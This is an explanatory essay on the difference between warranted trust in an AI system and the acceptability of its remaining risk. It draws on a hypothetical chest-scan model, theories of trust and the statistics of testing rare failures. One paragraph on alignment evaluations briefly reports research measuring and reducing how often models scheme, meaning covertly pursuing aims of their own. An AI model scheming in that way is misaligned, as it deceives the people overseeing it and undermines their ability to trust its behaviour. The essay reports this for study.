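# Warranted trust in an AI system and the acceptability of its remaining risk

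## Two questions to ask of an AI system

A person who calls an AI system safe or trustworthy may be making either of two judgements. The epistemic judgement is that the evidence gives good reason to expect the system to behave as its makers claim. The normative judgement is that it is right to impose the remaining risk of harm on the people who would be harmed. Engineers, regulators and AI companies make both judgements, often together, and people can easily mistake one for the other.

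A hypothetical hospital uses a model to read chest scans. If the model finds nothing urgent, it clears the scan, and the report goes into the patient's file without a radiologist looking at the scan. If it finds something urgent, a radiologist reads the scan. The vendor claims that the model misses 1 in 200 of the scans that show something urgent, such as a collapsed lung. At that rate, if 1,000 patients a year arrive with an urgent finding, the model wrongly clears about five of them.

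Is there good reason to believe the figure? Missing one of 200 urgent scans in the vendor's test gives the same miss rate as missing 100 of 20,000, but the larger test is much stronger evidence for that rate. The test scans may also have come from newer machines or younger patients than the hospital has.

Even if the figure is right, whether the hospital may expose its patients to that risk depends on how often radiologists miss such findings themselves, what a miss does to a patient, and whether patients know about the model and can refuse it. A larger test would not settle those matters.

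The invented rate is realistic. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a study of ChestLink, Oxipit's product for reporting normal chest X-rays with no human reader. ChestLink detected 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%), including 99.8% of the 617 critical ones. Radiologists' reports had caught 93.5% of the critical ones. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* reports 15 clinically significant disagreements between ChestLink and clinicians, or 0.15% of the roughly 9,800 scans that the software reported as normal. That figure isn't comparable with the hospital's 1 in 200, which is a share of urgent findings.

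### What the words mean

People rely on a system when they act on the expectation that it will do something, whatever they think of it. A night-shift doctor who sends a patient home because the model's report is clear relies on the model, even if she would rather have had a radiologist. She also trusts the model if she accepts being vulnerable to its failure because she believes it will do what she expects. Trustworthiness is a system's actual capacity to do what people trust it to do under stated conditions.

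*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) ties trust and trustworthiness to a contract, meaning a stated behaviour that the person counts on. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, so calling a model trustworthy is incomplete without saying for what. People can trust a model that lacks this capability or distrust one that has it. On this account, trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, though rival theories of trust add further conditions.

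The usual source for the vocabulary of safety is *Safety aspects* (2014), Guide 51 of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and residual risk as the risk that remains after measures to reduce it. The probability includes people's exposure to the hazard and their chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. To get from the hospital's miss rate of 1 in 200 to a risk, one also has to know how many patients have urgent findings, how badly a delay would hurt them, and how often a nurse would notice in time that a "clear" patient was struggling to breathe.

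ISO/IEC then define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that is "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", and they treat "acceptable" as a synonym. By this definition, nobody can call a product safe without estimating its risk and judging whether that risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC advise writers of standards to avoid the word "safe" where possible, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers take "safe" as a guarantee that no risk remains. Electropedia (2023), the IEC's online vocabulary, defines safety in much the same way and notes that people should define intolerable risk case by case.

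Such definitions rely on an old division of labour. Harold L. Davis described it in *Public safety*, a September 1976 *Physics Today* editorial about William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk*. He wrote that scientists and engineers can only measure or estimate risk, and that the public or its representatives must then decide whether it is acceptable. In his account, calling something safe means judging its risk acceptable.

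The ISO/IEC wording uses "accepted", but people sometimes accept risks they should not have to. A risk is accepted when people or institutions tolerate it, and acceptable when they ought to, given its size, its benefits, who bears it and who decided. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from the philosopher Behnam Taebi and adds that the people a technology affects may accept it only because they lack information or realistic alternatives.

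Autonomous scan reading shows how much acceptance can vary. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology and 5% endorsed autonomous AI. British rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign the final report, so the invented hospital could not lawfully operate in the UK. In the EU, a product gained certification in September 2026 to report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. These facts show what people and authorities accept, but deciding whether the British rule or the European certificate is right still requires an argument about acceptability.

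In the testing and assurance of AI systems, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace it to British nuclear regulation in 1965 and compare the versions now used for the most capable AI models. Clymer and colleagues ask for a rationale that a system is "unlikely to cause significant harm", while Buhl and colleagues ask for an argument that it is "safe enough to deploy". The second standard requires a judgement about how much safety is enough, whereas the first is mostly a matter of probabilities, though someone must still decide which harms are significant.

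An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to act as its developers and users intend, rather than what it is able to do. The hospital's test on urgent scans is a test of ability. An alignment evaluation would be appropriate if there were reason to wonder whether a model that had spotted a collapsed lung would report it. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research used a training method to cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues mention this result and suggest that the remaining scheming may fall under the residual risk that the developer accepts. The measurement is evidence of how often the model schemes, but whether a rate just under 1% is low enough for release is a separate question, and the answer would presumably differ between a chatbot and a system with access to a power grid.

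### The four combinations

Since good evidence can support a bad number, and weak evidence can surround a harmless tool, the two judgements yield four combinations.

| | The remaining risk is acceptable | The remaining risk is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong evidence for the claim** | Tests on tens of thousands of scans, many from this hospital, support the figure of 1 in 200. Radiologists miss more, and patients may ask for a human reader. | Equally large tests establish that the model misses 1 urgent finding in 20, far more than radiologists do. |
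| **Weak evidence for the claim** | An untested tool picks old scans for a teaching folder. A bad pick costs a lecturer a minute. | The hospital lets the model clear scans on the vendor's word alone. |

Breast screening in Germany is a candidate for the top left cell. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports a simulation of what would have happened if no radiologist had read the 56.7% of examinations that the AI tagged as normal. The cancer detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the control group (with an interval from 4.9% to 29.9%), and 15.0% fewer women would have had to come back for further tests. Radiologists did read those images, so the result has not been tested in practice. If it holds, the women who bear the risk also benefit from it, which makes the case for acceptability much easier.

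People forget the top right cell. A hospital can have excellent evidence that a system misses 1 case in 20, but that evidence won't reassure patients. Real cases are usually less stark, because a product that does well on one kind of error does badly on another. Nash and colleagues report that models reach sensitivities above 99% when developers set the threshold for autonomous use, but at specificities of 28% to 67%. This means the models flag between 33 and 72 of every 100 normal scans as possibly abnormal. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* describes the same trade-off, with some products finding more tumours than radiologists did but raising many more false alarms. Two hospitals could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether to buy a product.

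Two rulings from NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service in England on treatments and technologies, illustrate the bottom row. In January 2025 it allowed four AI tools to help staff find fractures on X-rays for two years while the companies gather missing evidence, including on how accurate the tools are in different populations. The tools had already had some testing, and NICE thought they may improve detection. It considered the clinical risk low because healthcare professionals still make the treatment decisions and a radiologist still reviews the image. Weak evidence about the tools is tolerable here because there is a credible limit on the harm their errors can do, but that limit also needs support. NICE lists over-reliance and the loss of staff skills among the risks, and either would weaken the human checks that keep the clinical risk low.

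NICE reached the opposite decision in 2023 on 13 products that analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer in people referred by a GP. It found no evidence on how accurately clinicians using the software identify lung abnormalities in this group compared with clinicians alone. It warned that using the software could lead to missed cancers, and said that the NHS should not use it for clinical decisions until more evidence exists. Centres already using such software could continue only with clinician review and under an evaluation framework. Evidence for one claim about a system may be of almost no use for another. One of the 13 products was ChestLink, which caught 99.8% of critical X-rays in the study above, but that study compared the software's reading with radiologists' reports, whereas NICE wanted to know how clinicians perform when they use the software for a particular group of patients.

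### A safe system that nobody tested

A second hospital might buy the same model from a vendor that has never tested it, because its director liked the demonstration and the modern screens. If the model also misses 1 urgent finding in 200 there, the patients would fare as well as those at the first hospital.

Jacovi and colleagues call the director's attitude unwarranted trust in a trustworthy model, and they note that such trust will not be betrayed. But if the model were replaced with a version that misses 1 in 20, the first hospital's tests would reveal the change and the hospital would become less confident in the model, while the director would like the screens as much as before. The director's confidence is therefore no guide to the model's quality, and a patient who heard about it would learn nothing about her own chances.

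Even if patients care only about outcomes and not about anyone's reasons, the decision to use a system has to rest on evidence, because nobody can see the long-run miss rate when the decision is made. A director who buys on the basis of demonstrations will sooner or later buy a bad model. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends the sceptical patient, arguing that withholding deference is the rational response when a system has not demonstrated its reliability. This holds even if the system would have served her well. Patients seem to want such evidence too. In the lung cancer consultation, a patient expert told NICE that people would be happy with the software as long as there was evidence that it is accurate.

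### Mistaking one answer for the other

Even if the figure of 1 in 200 is solid, the first hospital's board must still decide whether that risk is acceptable before it switches the model on. Van Lier and colleagues illustrate this with a playground. Even if most falls there do little damage, one would also want to know who is most exposed to the serious falls and whether further precautions were reasonable. An average can hide differences in exposure. If five patients in six face a miss rate of 1 in 250 and the sixth faces 1 in 100, the overall rate is still 1 in 200. This is a real concern, since Nash and colleagues note that some studies found lower sensitivity in minority ethnic groups.

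The opposite mistake is to treat a decision to accept a risk as evidence about the risk. Suppose the board did consider everything and signed, and a year later the hospital replaces its scanners. The risk register still lists an accepted miss rate of 1 in 200, but nobody has measured the rate on the new machines. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns about this pattern: an executive accepts a risk based on a summary, an operator later encounters the same risk as an ambiguous system state, and an auditor may then have to reconstruct whether what the executive accepted matched what the organisation deployed.

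Some definitions of trust make the two questions easier to confuse. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), trust in a technical system usually means that the remaining uncertainty "is acceptable", because the surrounding controls prevent some failures and contain others. The paper also requires the risk to be assessed beforehand and acknowledges that no arrangement of controls can make up for badly underestimating it. But a reader who remembers only the definition could take a sign-off on the remaining risk as proof that the system works.

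People confuse negative answers to the two questions in the same way. Only 5% of people in a survey endorse autonomous AI in radiology, but that is not evidence that the software misreads scans. Missing evidence doesn't indicate a high miss rate either. NICE turned down the lung cancer software because it could not assess the benefits or the risks, and some of those 13 products may be very good.

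## When trust in an AI system is warranted

The second hospital's director trusted the model for a bad reason, although the model was good. Identifying a good reason requires an account of warranted trust, and most such accounts start from trust between people.

### Trust and mere reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Trust, for Baier, means depending on another person's good will. In one of her examples, somebody has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, and people may have no choice but to keep buying there. They no longer trust their fellow customers, but they can rely on those customers' fear of the new security guards. In another, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not let down. Baier first defined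 trust as accepted vulnerability to another's possible but unexpected ill will. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* notes that philosophers often credit her with the idea that every breach of trust is a betrayal, when she wrote "betrayed, or at least let down".

Baier also treated trust as a three-place relation, in which one person trusts another with something valued. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly she meant it, because the parents trusted her with looking after the child, not with decorating. This part of the account suits AI well. The first hospital trusts its model with detecting urgent findings. If the model also began producing discharge instructions for nurses, even a perfect record of detecting collapsed lungs would not excuse that. Good will is harder to apply to AI, since nobody has shown that a scan-reading model has any.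 Writers on AI must either define trust without good will or deny that people can trust machines.

### Trust in a contract

Jacovi and colleagues base trust in an AI system on a contract, the stated behaviour that a person counts on, rather than on good will. They also require the person to believe that a bad outcome could really happen. A doctor who has already spotted a collapsed lung and runs the model out of curiosity risks nothing if it is wrong, so the question of trust doesn't arise. By this standard, asking volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

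They want the contract stated because the obvious candidate, "the model is correct", is vague. Suppose a model that sorts scans into two classes is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. An explanation then reveals that it is right on 90% of the scans from one machine and 10% of the scans from another, with equal numbers of each (the figures are invented, but the example follows theirs). Its overall accuracy hasn't changed, but a user who knows the pattern can now use it on scans from the first machine. She trusts that she can tell when the model is likely to be right and when it is likely to be wrong.

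A contract also applies only in a particular context, since a model may do well on cases like those in its training data and badly on rarer ones. One system can have many contracts, such as to flag urgent findings, protect patients' data and treat ethnic groups alike. A hospital can have warranted trust in one of these and warranted distrust in another. Jacovi and colleagues think such distrust is valuable because it lets people use an imperfect tool while guarding against its flaws.

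The director's trust was unwarranted because it came from the screens, not from the model's trustworthiness. Attractive screens and accurate models often go together because a developer with a large budget can pay for both, so a doctor who judges by the screens may be right more often than chance. But Jacovi and colleagues cite research in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

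Since warrant depends on what causes the trust, they propose to test for it by intervening, in three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change its real trustworthiness, by handicapping it, improving it or even swapping in an oracle that is always right.
3. Measure the trust again.

How much trust changes when a model becomes less reliable indicates how much of that trust is warranted. A hospital could count how often doctors send a patient home on a "clear" report alone, first with the model that misses 1 in 200 urgent findings and then with one that misses 1 in 20. But trust exists only when something is at stake, and no hospital should let the worse model clear real patients. Testing doctors on old scans, with a penalty for wrong calls, might be a compromise. Jacovi and colleagues call the methods for this kind of evaluation underdeveloped.

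The definition is also loose, because it requires that a change in the model's capability would change people's trust but doesn't specify the direction or the amount. If a less capable model also writes longer and more confident reports, doctors may trust it more. Their trust has then changed with the model's capability, so it is warranted under the definition as written. The definition is surely meant to cover only trust that rises and falls with trustworthiness, but it doesn't include that condition.

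### Looking inside the model or at its record

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust in a model. The first, intrinsic trust, comes from the model's reasoning. The user has to understand how the model actually reaches its decisions, and that process has to match her own view of good reasoning about the task. A small decision tree is easy to follow, but a layperson who doesn't know how a diagnosis should be made gains no intrinsic trust from reading one. A radiologist might gain some on learning that a model for diagnosing collapsed lungs relies on the edge of the lung. If she learned instead that it relies on the drains doctors insert after the diagnosis, she would have grounds for distrust.

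Extrinsic trust is based on the model's behaviour, and is "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme". The evidence can be an expert's opinion, the model's record in use, or a test set. An expert may bear none of the risk, and deciding whether to believe her is a matter of trusting people. Records from real use contain the most realistic cases, but nobody controls which cases they include. Test sets can target a particular contract, such as equal performance across ethnic groups, but the patients in them seldom match those the model is later used on.

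Test data support a contract only if the cases are representative and correctly labelled, conditions change little after the test, and the metric measures what the contract promises. The last condition is hard to meet when the contract is that the system will be fair, because formal measures of fairness each capture a different aspect, and no system can satisfy them all.

Most patients never see a test set or an explanation. They trust the hospital, which may in turn trust the vendor. When people trust an AI system because they trust its developer, Jacovi and colleagues classify this as trust between people and say that their notion of warrant is ill-defined for it. Their account of warrant therefore doesn't cover what is probably the most common way people come to trust an AI system.

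### Matching trust to capability

Research on automation offers a second account of when trust is warranted. In *Trust in automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See reviewed work on pilots, ships' crews and plant operators. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and undermined the benefits of automation. Lee and See call trust overtrust when it exceeds the automation's capabilities, distrust when it falls short of them, and calibrated when it matches them.

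A person's trust can match an AI system's capability by coincidence, so two further measures are useful. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. A doctor's trust has poor resolution if she would trust a model that misses 1 in 20 urgent findings about as much as one that misses 1 in 200, even if her level of trust is right for one of them. Specificity is how closely trust follows differences in capability between tasks and over time. A doctor's trust is specific if it differs between collapsed lungs and fractures when the model's ability does, and if it drops when new scanners make the model less accurate.

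People don't need to be suspicious by temperament to calibrate their trust well. Lee and See cite an experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. Trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, though Lee and See say this explanation needs more research.

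Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, since a doctor may trust a model and have no time to open it. Measuring the attitude is difficult. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that scores the user's trust, *H*, and the system's trustworthiness, *M*, from 0 to 1 as it runs, and registers overtrust when *H* − *M* exceeds a threshold. They ran it for 144 steps over 15 sessions on hiring, financial and legal tasks. The trust score depends mainly on whether the user adopts the chatbot's output, with an effective weight of 0.845 against 0.155 for the user's own ratings, so it largely measures reliance. The trustworthiness score starts from a general benchmark and then follows an observer's annotations. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot never observes the user's actual trust or the system's actual trustworthiness.

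The researchers' design prescribed explanations to repair overtrust, but corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases they observed. Six cases are very few, though the result fits the idea that people's trust should respond to what a system gets right and wrong.

### Reliable processes that nobody can inspect

A modern model performs far too many steps for anyone to follow. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, address the same problem in computer simulations. They call a process opaque to a person who can't access and check all the steps that justify its result, and they argue that belief in the result can still be justified. Their solution, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Here the process is a reliable simulation. Goldman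 illustrates the theory with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, another good cup tomorrow is more likely than if an unreliable machine made today's by luck.

Someone still has to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of support:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its mathematical model correctly and that the results match measurements of the world
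- robustness analysis, which checks whether different models agree
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own

Goldman's theory doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek bring that requirement back at a second step, where a researcher who appeals to a verification method has to give reasons for thinking the method works. Those reasons depend on further methods, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the chain ends. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* builds on their theory and gives a practical motive for the second step. It requires people who act on a result to justify believing it, because errors can have serious moral and legal consequences.

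Durán's *Beyond Transparency* extends the theory from simulations to algorithms in general. One objection to this extension comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argued that one egregious error can undermine an algorithm's reliability even if it barely changes the error rate. For example, a face-recognition system might almost always identify the right suspect but then pick out an innocent person. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies that such errors arise when the indicators of reliability were inadequate, incorrect or missing. Durán describes a neural network that supposedly recognised criminals by their faces with about 95% accuracy. No theory of crime supported the result, so accuracy was the wrong indicator. In another case, a system flagged a woman as a drug abuser because it counted her pets' prescriptions as hers, and nobody had checked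 for that error.

For errors that look random, Durán suggests running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic. Rerunning it would not help the hospital much, because a fixed model will normally miss the same scan every time. Trying other scans of similar patients would be more informative. Durán also leaves it to the relevant community to recognise which errors are egregious, and says that no moral or political feature need define them. But radiologists probably could not rank a missed collapsed lung above a missed old rib fracture without thinking about what happens to the patient.

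### A lucky guess, a persuasive screen and an opaque model

Three cases bring out where these accounts agree.

| | Jacovi and colleagues | Lee and See | Durán and Formanek |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that guesses at random correctly clears one scan, and the doctor trusts it | Unwarranted | Overtrust | Belief not justified |
| Attractive screens alone persuade the doctor to trust a good model | Unwarranted | Perhaps calibrated, with poor resolution | Reliable process, but the doctor has no reasons to think so |
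| An opaque model passes large, representative tests, and the doctor trusts it for that reason | Warranted, from outside evidence | Calibrated if her trust fits the results | Belief justified |

All three hold that a lucky guess doesn't warrant trust. According to Jacovi and colleagues, sociologists tend to judge trust between people by how it turns out, so trust was justified if the other person didn't betray it. Under that rule, a doctor's trust in a model that answered by coin flip would be warranted whenever the answer was right.

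These accounts differ on the doctor who trusts a model because its screens are persuasive. If the model is good and the screens happen to inspire the right amount of trust, a single measurement would show that she is well calibrated. The problem shows only when the model is varied, as in the three-step test, and if her trust did not change, she would also have poor resolution. On the simplest form of reliabilism, her belief that a patient is well might even be justified, because it came from a reliable model. Her trust fails the second step, because liking the screens is not a reason to think that the model works.

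None of the three accounts requires an explanation of the opaque model, but Lee and See give a reason to want one. They list three bases for trust in automation: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. Trust that rests on only one of these can be fragile. A doctor who knows only the model's test results has little basis for interpreting a strange mistake and may abandon the model too quickly.

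The accounts complement each other. Evidence of reliability gives a person reasons to trust a model, calibration concerns how much she should trust it, and the causal test checks whether her trust depends on what the model can do.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people should speak of relying on AI rather than trusting it, because trust presupposes motives or responsibility that machines lack. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* makes a related practical point, that a human operator knows a bad decision may damage her future, whereas an AI system has no career or professional standing to protect. Engineers can repair a system that causes harm by modifying it, or switch it off, but the threat of this could not have deterred the system.

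Jacovi and colleagues prefer "trust" because people attribute intentions to AI but not to a stool. This is a good reason for psychologists to use the word, but it doesn't answer Ryan, since people could be mistaken about what kind of thing AI is.

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp (2023) define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that an artefact gets obligations from its functions. A knife ought to cut because its designer meant it to, and also because knives have cut in the past and that benefit helps explain why people still have them. Neither source of obligation requires the knife to have a mind.

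The second source matters when the design itself is poor. A diagnostic system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours may do everything its design requires, but it is plainly less trustworthy than one that finds them. Simion and Kelp can explain this, because diagnostic systems continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, and that function overrides the design when the two conflict. They think such cases are a problem for Katherine Hawley's rival theory, on which trustworthiness is a matter of avoiding unfulfilled commitments, because it would count a self-driving car as trustworthy even if the car never took on a commitment to drive anyone anywhere.

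Simion and Kelp's account works best for tools with a clear function and a history of use. A new kind of system has no past benefits to explain its existence, and a general-purpose chatbot has so many uses that it is hard to say which ones create obligations. Products also survive for reasons that don't benefit their users, such as being hard to stop using. And even if a function can create obligations, the model can't be held accountable for breaking them. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), a response to Simion and Kelp, holds that trustworthy AI needs both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it.

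Ryan's objection therefore matters more for whom a patient may blame than for what the hospital needs to know. Anyone who prefers the term "warranted reliance" would still want the system tested on representative scans.

Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition, whereas Jacovi and colleagues define it as a capability. The difference matters because a model that can detect a collapsed lung but fails to report it has the capability without the disposition.

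*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) describes a system's trustworthiness as a profile of capabilities that it must maintain over time in its context of use. Two systems of the same kind count as the same system if they perform the same technical function, meet the same criteria of trustworthiness and keep compatible levels of it. This matters in practice because developers retrain their models. If the vendor updates the scan reader in March, the hospital's trust carries over only if the new version still has the old profile. Ferrario's criterion specifies what must stay the same, but the hospital has to run new tests to find out whether it did.

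### From "1 in 200" to "safe"

Trust is always warranted with respect to a particular contract. Suppose the first hospital's contract is that the model misses at most 1 in 200 urgent findings on scans from that hospital. Good tests can warrant trust in that contract, just as they could if the rate were 1 in 20, but the hospital can't tell from the warrant whether either rate is low enough.

If the contract is "the model is safe," someone must decide which miss rate counts as safe before anyone can test whether the model meets it. One hospital board might tolerate a rate of 1 in 100, or ten missed patients a year, and another no more than 1 in 500, or two a year. Both boards can read the same test report and have the same warranted trust that the rate is 1 in 200, but the model meets the contract only by the first board's standard.

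The standard can also change while the model stays the same. A board might call the model safe because it misses 1 urgent finding in 200, while the hospital's radiologists miss 1 in 50. If better training then reduces the radiologists' rate to 1 in 400, the model is no longer safe by the board's own standard. No test of the model could reveal this, because its miss rate is still 1 in 200, and trust in that rate is as warranted as before.

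Some accounts of trustworthiness already contain such a standard. Simion and Kelp hold that a system can truly be called trustworthy if it comes close enough to perfect trustworthiness, and that the context determines how close it must come. The context includes the speaker's practical interests, so "trustworthy" can mean different things when used by patients and by the hospital's stakeholders. Ding and colleagues likewise let the designer decide how large a gap to permit between trust and trustworthiness, and recommend a smaller gap where the risk is higher. The policy label "trustworthy AI" raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it covers fairness, privacy and much else besides accuracy.

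Even in the contract that specifies a miss rate, someone decided which findings are urgent and chose to count misses but not false alarms. But anyone can read those choices in the contract, and evidence can then settle whether the model meets its terms. By contrast, a doctor who trusts a vendor's assurance that the model is "safe" also accepts the vendor's view of how many missed patients are tolerable, possibly without learning the number.

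## How test results support confidence in a safety claim

Suppose the vendor's figure of 1 in 200 comes from a test on 3,000 scans with urgent findings, of which the model missed 15, for an estimated miss rate of 0.5%. Another 3,000 scans of the same kind might easily have produced 11 misses or 19, so statisticians also report a range. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28% to 0.82%. For the first hospital, with 1,000 urgent patients a year, that means about three to eight missed patients in an average year.

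The interval narrows as the test grows. At the same miss rate, it runs from 0.01% to 2.8% for a test on 200 scans and from 0.41% to 0.61% for one on 20,000.

Strictly speaking, the 95% means that if the vendor repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. But people usually want to know how strongly the evidence justifies believing a claim, which also depends on what they had reason to believe before the test. With 3,000 scans and no strong reason beforehand to believe or doubt the claim, the two interpretations give similar numbers.

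A claim about safety therefore needs a rate and a degree of confidence, and one test supports many such pairs:

| Claim about the true miss rate | Confidence after 15 misses in 3,000 scans |
|---|---|
| At most 1 in 200 | 43% |
| At most 1 in 130 | 95% |
| At most 1 in 100 | 99.8% |

These figures come from assuming that a model's miss rate is exactly at the limit and calculating how often it would miss more than 15 scans. A model that misses 1 in 100 would miss 30 of the 3,000 on average, and would miss 15 or fewer only 0.2% of the time. The vendor's 1 in 200 is a reasonable best estimate, but the test gives slightly less than 50% confidence that the true rate is no higher. To claim that limit with high confidence, the vendor needs a model that misses fewer than 1 in 200.

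### A test with no failures

If the model had caught every urgent scan in the test, the estimated miss rate would be zero, which nobody should believe. A simple formula, the rule of three, gives an upper limit instead:

1. If the model misses each urgent scan with probability *p*, and one result has no bearing on the next, it catches all *n* scans with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a perfect result would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. At any higher miss rate, a perfect result would be even less likely.
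3. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

If a test produces no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of scans. So 600 scans without a miss support a limit of 1 in 200, and 3,000 support a limit of 1 in 1,000. With a single miss, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so the vendor would need about 950 scans to support a limit of 1 in 200.

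### Failures too rare to test for

The rarer a failure is, the longer a test must run to support a claim about its rate. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how long this would take for driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than ordinary traffic, a driverless fleet would have to cover three divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. To measure its death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

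Even 275 million miles is optimistic, because a good system can easily fail the test through bad luck. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and would pass, by having none, only 5% of the time. A fleet half as deadly would pass 22% of the time, and one a tenth as deadly about 74% of the time.

Google's self-driving project had logged about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million in March. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the pace at about 50 million miles a quarter, so the fleet presumably passed 275 million in July. Waymo reached this mileage by carrying passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked whether developers could show that the cars were safe before release.

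Driving 275 million miles completes the demonstration only if no deaths occur, and one death raises the requirement to about 435 million. The comparison with human drivers is also inexact, because the benchmark covers all American roads while Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

Measuring the rate of more common events takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a few million miles without failure could be enough for injuries and crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 25% either way. Waymo itself reports that its cars have 94% fewer crashes with serious or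 fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. This is good evidence about serious crashes, but it supports a conclusion about deaths only if serious crashes are about as likely to be fatal when software is driving as when a human is.

Testing cannot feasibly show that flight software is as reliable as it needs to be. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that is allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure in a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend a similar requirement.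 If a critical system fails on average once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Fixing faults during testing doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed its first bug and on 0.08% after they removed its sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining faults are ones they rarely see.

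Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without failure should give it a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it lasts a further million is about 0.1%. An observer can be more optimistic only by using other evidence, such as the developer's record. If a developer's last eight products all met their target, similar reasoning gives the ninth a 9 in 10 chance of doing so. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this too generous, because new software is seldom similar enough to the old.

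A scan reader is much easier to test than flight software. According to Butler and Finelli, the time needed depends on how often a system acts and how quickly testers can feed it cases. A system that acts once a month, and can be tested in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing to show that it meets the aircraft standard. The hospital's model can also read years of archived scans in a short time, but somebody must know the right answer for each one. To support a miss rate of 1 in a million, the vendor would need three million urgent scans without a miss, or 3,000 years' worth of the hospital's urgent patients.

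### When doubt outweighs the claimed rate

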